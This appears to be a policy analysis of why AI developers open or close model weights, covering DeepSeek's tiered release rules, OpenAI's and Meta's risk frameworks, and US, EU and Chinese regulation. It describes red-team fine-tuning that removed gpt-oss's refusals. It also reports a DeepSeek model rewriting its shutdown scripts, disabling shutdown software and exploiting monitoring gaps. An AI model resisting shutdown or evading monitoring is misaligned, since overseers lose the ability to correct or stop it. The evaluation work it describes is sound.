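Standing may affect openness only because it changes what a company could earn. A developer with a poor model cannot sell much access to it, so it loses little by publishing the model. As the model improves relative to competing models, the developer could earn more by keeping it closed.

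This is the reasoning behind the extra cost of openness near the frontier that Jamison and Yu include in their equations. Their formula for it is:

extra cost = maximum cost × e^(−sensitivity × gap to the frontier) × openness

Here e is about 2.718, and openness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the maximum cost is 10 units, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the model is fully open. The extra cost would be 0.9 units at Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 11.9 points, and 5.9 units at Muse Spark's gap of 2.6 points. A benefit of 3 units from outside developers would therefore justify publishing Maverick but not Muse Spark.

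The values in this example are invented. Jamison and Yu estimated that the extra cost was close to zero, possibly because their sample leaves out every model that a company closed after finding openness too expensive.

If standing affects openness only through revenue, companies with the same standing but different sources of income should behave differently, and a company should be able to change its policy when its business changes, even if its standing does not. Nvidia and Aleph Alpha illustrate the first prediction. Both trailed the frontier, but Nvidia had chips to sell and published its models, while Aleph Alpha sold access to its models and did not publish them. Mistral illustrates the second. It charged for private commercial use of Large 2 but allowed most of that use for free with Large 4, after it had built a hosting business to protect.

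Mistral's private deployments are also evidence against a tight link between standing and income. They suggest that a model need not be near the frontier to be worth selling if it suits some buyers better than the free alternatives do. The point at which closing becomes worthwhile therefore differs from company to company, which helps explain why distance from the frontier predicts so little.

Prices do not show that closing a model lets its developer charge more, either. Outside China, Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $6 per million output tokens for the open Qwen3.8-Max. It charged less for the closed Qwen4-Max, $1.50 and $4.50, according to Stan. Both models have 2.4 trillion weights. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes was the same price as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba may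 still earn more from Qwen4-Max, since every customer has to buy it from Alibaba or its partners, but any gain would have to come from higher volume or lower costs.

Royalties could further weaken the link between standing and openness. Alibaba reportedly planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Meta requires the largest companies that build on Muse Spark Open to sign a separate agreement. If developers can collect royalties, they will lose less money by publishing a strong model, so a better rank will give them less reason to close. But Alibaba closed its next flagship three months later, so the prospect of royalties was not enough to keep it open.

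### Sincere convictions that give way

A change of policy does not show that the original conviction was insincere, although people often treat conviction and self-interest as alternatives and conclude that it does. Someone can sincerely value openness and still limit what they will sacrifice for it.

Suppose a founder would give up as much as $100 million a year to keep the company's models open. While the company is behind, selling access would bring in only $20 million a year, so it publishes its models. Once it catches up, selling access would bring in $1 billion a year, so it stops publishing them. The founder's values never changed, but they affected the outcome, because a founder who didn't care about openness might have closed the models to earn the $20 million. An outsider would see only that the company published its models while it was behind and stopped after it caught up.

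A developer's statement in favour of openness is therefore weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice to stay open if it made the statement when it had little to lose. DeepSeek's promise is more credible than most, because the company kept it after R1's success had given it more to lose. But DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund, so it may find staying open easier than a company that needs income from its models. Moonshot has behaved more consistently than its founder's early remark about leaders would suggest.

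Some convictions about openness were conditional from the start. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness relied partly on Meta not selling access to its models, so he could change the policy without contradicting himself once Meta planned to sell access. His 2026 essay relies more on an argument about the distribution of power. That argument does not depend on Meta's competitive standing, although it also suited a company trying to catch up with closed rivals.

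Developers can also give up a conviction against openness. Robin Li had mocked open models for months, but within weeks of DeepSeek's success Baidu promised to make its next model open. Li may have changed his mind about what was good for Baidu, about open models in general, or both. We can't tell which from his statements, because he had defended closed models mainly by arguing that they were better, and R1 was evidence against that claim. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between its safety policy and its income, because both favour closed weights.

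## Who is likely to release the weights of a dangerous model?

Here, a dangerous model is one that would substantially help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon. One of the leading companies will probably build such a model first, and all the leaders keep their flagship models closed, which lets them watch for misuse and ban customers. If followers release their weights while the leaders don't, the capability becomes available for download when the first follower willing to publish it catches up.

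### The first willing follower

Suppose a leading developer launches a closed model with a dangerous capability, and three followers, A, B and C, match it after 4, 7 and 12 months. Suppose also that the chance of a follower publishing its own model's weights rises with its lag, as the hypothesis predicts, from 30% for A to 70% for B and 90% for C.

If the three decide independently, the chance that anyone can download the capability after four months is 30%. B publishes in 70% of the cases in which A stayed closed, which adds 49 percentage points and brings the total to 79%. C publishes in 90% of the remaining 21%, so the total after a year is about 98%.

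A large number of reluctant developers can have a similar effect. If ten followers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing their weights, the chance that at least one would release them would be about 65%. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the threat that Chinese AI poses to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights.

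Real developers do not decide independently. Suppose all three followers answer to the same government, which has a 10% chance of banning such releases. To keep each developer's overall chance of publishing the same as before, assume that without a ban A would publish a third of the time, B 78% of the time and C always.

| Months after the leader | Follower | Its own chance of publishing | Chance that someone has published, if decisions are independent | The same, with a 10% chance of a shared ban |
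|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | B | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| 12 | C | 90% | 98% | 90% |

The chance that the capability stays closed for the whole year rises from 2% to 10%, even though no developer has become more cautious. Developers also imitate one another, which makes their decisions correlated. Several Chinese companies opened their models after DeepSeek's success with R1, and a serious accident with an open model could lead many of them to close their models at the same time.

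The order of the chances matters too. Suppose that conviction decides who publishes and that the closest follower is the most willing to publish, with chances of 90%, 30% and 70% for A, B and C. The total chance after a year is still 98%, but it is already 90% after four months. Both explanations of openness can therefore predict that a capability will get out, but at times many months apart. Moonshot's record looks more like the second case, since it published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score.

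The usual estimates of the lag, three to seven months, also compare only public models. A leader may have had a capability for months before launching a model with it, so the time between developing a capability and its becoming available in a downloadable model can be longer than estimated.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has published the weights of every flagship model so far, but on 3 December 2026 it adopted rules that could stop it from publishing a future one. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy's 12-page summary, in which DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

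DeepSeek will assess each model separately for its hosted service and for download, and a model that passes for one may fail for the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The main difference is guardrails, which are filters on DeepSeek's servers that check what goes into and comes out of the model. Guardrails don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek will run its tests without them on every model it plans to publish. For each group of users, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

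DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three tiers in each of the four domains. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall ranking does not decide its tier, so a mediocre model that is unusually good at hacking could be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Capability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
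|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it; the committee must also approve |

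In L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after a release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, which a downloader cannot simply undo. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy and other teams, and may invite outside experts as needed. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

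DeepSeek's rule thus depends partly on its relative standing. A model moves from L1 to L2 when it leads the best open model, the same measure Habibi used, and from L2 to L3 when it reaches the frontier. DeepSeek has promised to release weights by default while it is behind the frontier and to withhold them by default if it catches up, at least in four dangerous fields. Its stated reason is safety, but someone who saw only the releases could mistake the policy for an attempt to protect a commercial lead.

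### A reference that moves

Other companies' releases can change a model's tier. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2. If a competitor releases an open model that scores 65 the week before DeepSeek's release, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although its hacking ability hasn't changed. Likewise, a model that scores 72 would fall from L3 to L2 if a leader launched a closed model that scored 80.

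A release in L1 cannot raise the lower line, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one people can already download. The line rises when someone publishes a stronger model, which could be DeepSeek, after an L2 or L3 review, or a developer with no such policy. Each of these releases makes the next one easier for every developer that uses a similar rule.

DeepSeek can reply that L2 and L3 models also have to pass an absolute test. Its red lines draw on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI. In that framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A model that came too close to a red line would fail the review, however many similar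 models competitors had already published.

This answers much of the objection, but it leaves a gap in L1. If a careless competitor published a model past a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could fall in L1 and skip the red-line analysis. It would still have to pass the usual safety assessment, and DeepSeek has said that it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The company will record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which would let its staff notice a series of small steps towards a red line. It is unclear how much weight they would give that record.

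Outsiders will find DeepSeek's red-line analysis hard to check. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis of its safety margins. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts more generally whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

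So far DeepSeek has probably given up nothing by adopting the policy. In November 2026 Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of the company's large model, was less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous field it tested. The model would probably be in L1 in all of those fields. The promise to hold back, like Liang Wenfeng's 2024 promise to stay open, will mean more once DeepSeek has something to lose by keeping it.

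Z.ai may be moving in a similar direction. Its staff wrote the framework for open-weight models with Tse and others at Concordia AI. The framework applies only to models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, so whether a developer faces the extra scrutiny again depends on its competitive standing. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower warning levels for open models than for closed ones, because a company that hosts a closed model can reduce some of the risk by monitoring use and restricting access. This is guidance and does not commit Z.ai to withholding any particular model.

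### How OpenAI cleared gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested whether attackers could train the larger model to reach its "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, compared with those already available.

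In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI attacked their own model. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking contests.

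The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one of four in-house biology tests. It did worse than o3 on the other three and at hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so it concluded that the worst-case version of gpt-oss was below High too.

Wallace and colleagues found a closer result when they compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, whose weights were already public. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. But before the extra training, and without a browser, at least one of the other models came close to gpt-oss or beat it on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, which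 contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which they treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Anyone who tries that has to get past OpenAI's monitoring and may lose their account, so this comparison understates the importance of the release.

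Because OpenAI could not fix gpt-oss after publishing it, the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to existing dangers. Chinese developers' open models had therefore made the release easier to justify. A year earlier, before R1, K2 and Qwen3, the same model would have been far ahead of every open model in biology, though it could still have passed the absolute test. OpenAI had already treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and a model at that level would have failed the test whatever competitors had published.

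### Meta's fixed baseline

Meta relies less on other companies' models when it decides what is dangerous. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each, Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and then tests how much a model would contribute.

| Threshold | Meaning | Rule for deployment |
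|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios | Deploy |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing the model could contribute in this way, or deploying it could uniquely make a scenario possible and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The same, with limits on further development |

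An outcome counts only if it is "net new", meaning people could not already achieve it with existing tools *other than general-purpose AI*. Several of the cyberattack scenarios similarly measure the time or money an attacker saves compared with a world without frontier AI. A competitor's release therefore does not raise Meta's baseline as it does DeepSeek's. Even if ten open models could already help a novice make a known weapon, that outcome would still count as net new for an eleventh model from Meta.

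Meta does consider other companies' models. Early in its process, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models and tests them to predict how its own model will behave. The word "uniquely" in the critical threshold may also let Meta argue that its model falls short of that threshold because another model already does the same thing. But Meta's model could still reach the high threshold, which doesn't require uniqueness.

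A model at the high threshold might meet safety requirements as a hosted service but not as a download, because its safeguards would have to withstand attempts to remove them. OpenAI's experiment suggests that training a model to refuse is not enough. Meta promises to update its safety report when it makes a closed model open.

If Meta followed these rules strictly, it would withhold a sufficiently dangerous model whatever its rank. But the rules have a weak point, because Meta does not define "substantially" with a number. Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the decision. Meta has also changed its rules. In version 1.1, it promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, but the second version lets development continue if the risk is "within acceptable levels".

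### Does a small addition matter?

DeepSeek's L1 tier and OpenAI's relative test both rest on marginal risk, the idea that a developer is responsible for what its release adds to existing dangers. If criminals can already download a model that writes working malware, withholding a weaker one denies honest users the benefits of openness and does little to stop the criminals. Judging a release by its total capability would also blame the developer for help people could get from a textbook or a search engine.

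The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, the best open model scores 70, and every developer considers an increase of five points acceptable. After six such increases, an open model reaches 100, though each developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. An absolute limit at 90 would have stopped the series after the fourth release.

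A developer might answer that refusing to publish is pointless if a competitor will publish next month. In the example with three followers, if B never publishes, the chance that someone has published after a year falls only from 98% to 93%, but the chance after seven months falls from 79% to 30%. B's restraint would mostly delay publication by about five months, until C arrived.

A five-month delay protects people better against some dangers than others. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product can often fix it in that time, and security teams can use closed models to search for flaws before attackers have an open one. Nobody can develop and distribute a new vaccine that quickly, so the delay does less to protect people against a biological weapon. A marginal comparison based only on test scores on the day of release does not account for this difference.

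It can also miss how many people can use a model. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so for now the main worry is misuse by well-funded attackers. A smaller model with the same test score would show no increase in capability, but it could make that capability available to many more people.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of possible safeguards, lists as open questions how much more risk open models pose than closed ones and how well the safeguards work. Closed models can cause harm too, and attackers sometimes trick them. But the provider of a hosted model can quickly cut off a customer's access, so it seems wrong to treat a capability as already public because a closed model has it. DeepSeek's rule is the more careful one in this respect, because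 it uses the closed frontier to trigger the strictest review, not to justify publishing.

### What tests of open models have found

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed recent evaluation of a leading open developer's model. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the tests or conclusions. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3), and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

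The DeepSeek model could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology it did better than human comparison groups on some tests, and it might help people with practical laboratory problems or interpreting DNA sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was extensive but not the best among the models compared. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

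In these results, the model ranks below the best open and closed models in all the dangerous fields. This is reassuring about DeepSeek but less so about openness in general, because people can also download the stronger Chinese models.

Weaker capabilities also did not mean better protection. When attackers adapted their methods to the model's defences, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the field, with the largest gain in biology. A downloaded copy runs without those guardrails unless the user adds their own. Concordia AI also tested the model only through an interface, without retraining it the way OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of it than these tests did.

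In loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution with these figures because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar behaviour in October. According to a Chinese safety group, DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

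It is not clear that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks for open models because they see no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse, but DeepSeek includes it in its policy. One reason to think DeepSeek has the better case is that a company hosting a misbehaving model can at least switch off its own copies.

The evidence on biology is older but suggests a small gap between open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites results showing that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But the models in OpenAI's study were much worse than experts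 at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so a high score on one test does not mean a model could guide a novice through the whole process. For hacking, AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months is a better guide to when open models will gain the next capability.

### Do developers that fall behind take more risks?

The first follower willing to release a dangerous model's weights would be a greater worry if being behind also made developers careless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

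In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 2 or 2.4 points immediately, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe, depending on the other player's choice. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

The danger in playing Unsafe was a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. It could strike only a player who won or tied, with this probability:

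chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a group with a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would also affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often. They then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move mattered most. When the race was level and a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

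Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

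The result may not apply to AI companies for several other reasons. The game had two players and lasted about nine rounds, while real companies have many rivals, answer to regulators and have a public reputation to protect. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous model harms other people. It also fell only on winners, so a player who expected to lose had little reason to be careful. Choosing Unsafe also made a player faster, but publishing weights does not speed up a company. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cutting back on safety tests than about openness. It gives some support to the worry that when one company rushes, others will too.

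### Which developer comes first?

Trailing the frontier is a poor guide to which developer is most likely to publish a dangerous capability. xAI and ByteDance have trailed the leaders and kept their flagships closed, while Amazon kept its Nova models closed but published the weights of Ergo, a model about six months behind the frontier. The most likely developer is one that is close to the frontier and has kept publishing weights as it got closer, and Moonshot fits that description best. But Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing it, so it may publish a model that is near the frontier in general ability and some way behind it in the dangerous fields.

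DeepSeek has the longer record of openness, but its new policy would make it more careful just as it caught up. Meta tends to publish a model after launching a better one, which puts its open models a few more months behind. OpenAI has published weights only when it judged that they would add little to what was already available. A newcomer with no safety policy could overtake all of them, and it would take only one release to make a dangerous model's weights public.

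Z.ai has promised "safety hardening" for GLM-5.4 before it releases the weights. This will be an early test of whether developers can separate a model's general ability from its dangerous skills. Once the weights are out, anyone can compare the released model with the hosted one to see how much hacking ability the hardening removed, and then see how much of it returns after a few days of retraining.

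## Should laws and policies treat a developer's openness as stable?

Some policies depend only on models that developers have already published. If a university builds a course around Kimi K3, it can go on using its copy even if Moonshot never publishes another model. Other policies depend on developers continuing to publish their models. A health service that plans to run open models for ten years will want newer versions, and a government that gives a developer cheap computing time because its models are open expects the next one to be open too.

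Developers change their openness policies too often for governments to assume that open releases will continue. Of the fourteen policy changes compared earlier, thirteen came between December 2023 and November 2026, and Alibaba made four of them within 20 months.

### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates open models more lightly. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that a developer that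 charges for an open model cannot claim the exemption.

The exemption also stops at models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Regulators presume this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

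Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The developer of a model above that threshold must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

Licence requirements narrow the exemption further. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open all have such conditions, so they would probably not qualify whatever their size.

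Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for oversimplifying openness. But its exemption for open models applies to individual models rather than to companies, which is a great strength. Mistral campaigned for lighter rules on open models and closed its flagship model soon afterwards. Its earlier open releases would not have earned the closed model an exemption under the Act.

### Can an exemption change a developer's choice?

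Qiu and colleagues built a game to find out when such rules work. A regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for any model that falls below it. In the EU's case, the penalty is the cost of the paperwork that open models are exempt from. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, and a second company adapts the model for a particular use. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.

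The developer's payoff is:

payoff = (reputation × openness + revenue share × (1 − openness)) × final performance − baseline performance × openness − running cost × final performance × (1 − openness) − penalty, if openness is below the threshold

Final performance depends on how much the second company improves the model, which is easier if the model is open:

final performance = baseline performance + openness × (1 − revenue share × (1 − openness) − running cost × openness) ÷ 2

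In one of the paper's examples, reputation is 0.1, running cost is 0.05, and the developer gets a 0.97 share of revenue from bargaining under regulation. The table keeps those values fixed and compares a weak model with one whose baseline performance is ten times as high.

| Baseline performance | Threshold | Payoff if closed, before the penalty | Payoff if opened to the threshold | Penalty needed to make the developer open |
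|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.920 | 0.572 | 0.348 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.920 | −0.097 | None is enough |

The developer of the weak model would open it enough to meet either threshold under a modest penalty. The developer of the strong model would not meet the higher threshold under any penalty, because opening the model that far would lose money. It would pay a penalty of up to 0.92 and withdraw the model if the penalty were higher. A regulator who wants that developer to open its model has to lower the threshold and set a substantial penalty.

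For weak models, the rule can leave both companies better off. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer's payoff rises from 0.048 without regulation to 0.058, and the second company's rises from 0.048 to 0.109, because openness lets it improve the model a great deal. For strong models, regulation can at best move money from the developer to the second company.

A general formula in the paper gives a required penalty of about 0.2 for the weak model, while the direct calculation gives 0.034. The formula's result is too high because it includes improvements to the closed model that only an open model would receive. The direct calculation is consistent with the paper's example, in which a penalty of 0.05 is enough.

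If the theory is right, a fixed exemption becomes less effective as a developer's models improve. A penalty of 0.05 keeps the weak model open but has no effect on the strong one, so the rule fails when the developer has most to gain by closing. Qiu and colleagues suggest penalties that rise with performance. But their game has no rival developers, and a strong free competitor would reduce what a closed model could earn, however good it was. They also assume that more openness is generally good and leave the safety risks to later work.

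### American support for open models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that the United States needed leading open models, which could become standards for business and research around the world. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. The government would help start-ups and academics get computing power, and help small businesses adopt open models.

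If one developer stopped releasing its models openly, researchers would still have the computing power they had gained, and businesses would still have their experience with open models. But the larger aim of having leading American open models depends on companies that the government does not control. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks after the plan came out, but Meta closed its flagship model less than nine months later.

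On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the United States still lacked an open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Meta had released Muse Spark Open five weeks earlier, and Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Both companies had their own reasons for these releases and could decide differently next year.

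### The dispute over Chinese models

American companies that want strong open models have mostly turned to Chinese ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used them for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The debate over restricting Chinese open models intensified on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet (Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Three days later, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, demanding that the government bar every company it does business with from using Chinese open models. This would affect far more users than a ban covering only federal agencies.

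Businesses lobbied against restrictions. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes letters from the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, and from large companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The large companies argued that early regulation of open models would stifle competition and push innovation overseas. One start-up founder predicted that cutting off Chinese models would bankrupt hundreds of American companies at once.

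Their main argument is that Chinese open models cost less. An analyst at OpenRouter put the models' prices 60% to 80% below those of leading American ones, and American companies on OpenRouter devoted more than 30% of their weekly usage to them between February and July. The newspaper also makes a security argument, saying that Hugging Face staff had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help fight off an attack by an OpenAI model that had got out of control.

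Most of the companies that signed these letters had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and start-ups save money by using them. Meta had closed its own flagship in April and was preparing to publish Muse Spark 1.2. A company can lobby for everyone's right to publish while keeping its own best model closed, so lobbying is poor evidence of what it will release.

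The two House committees accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them. They also say that state funds and subsidised computing let these developers sell at a loss. On security, they cite an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees take this as proof that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind, but a five-month lag is within the range that AISI had already measured for hacking ability.

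The committees also argue that Chinese openness will not last. They point out that new licences make some large users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. They compare the situation with Huawei's cheap network equipment, which American carriers installed and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The committees are right that an altered and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. But by their own estimate, replacing a model can take months, while removing the Huawei equipment took years. Moonshot and the Chinese government also can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that runs on an American company's computers, so a company that relies on Chinese open models mainly risks losing future versions. Hosted models are easier to interrupt, as Anthropic's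 customers found in June when a US government order suspended two of its models.

### Where American policy stands

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not imposed a general ban on these models by mid-October. It also had not responded to the copying allegations by adding developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, and Americans could still download its models. Zhou describes a mix of limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American open models.

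Little had changed by early December. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' November recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are used. Two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to back cheaper American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

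The Commerce Department's newest rule, from 16 November, restricts sales of AI chips to certain data centres abroad but does not cover model weights (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right points, although developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Tighter chip controls might also have the unwanted effect of leading to more open Chinese models if, as Kyle Chan has suggested, a shortage of computers encourages Chinese developers to publish.

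### Openness and control in China

Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July 2026 became famous for its call to encourage open source, but it also stressed security, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The first of Xi's four views on AI favoured openness and innovation, and the second called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Chinese officials have used this pairing for years, and the country's rules on generative AI promise equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

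He also reasons that the Chinese government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have found their risks acceptable. He thinks officials worry little about dissidents using open models, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, and that cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), likewise expects that China may find models too dangerous to publish once they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

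That July, Chinese officials were already talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The targets include leading general-purpose models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

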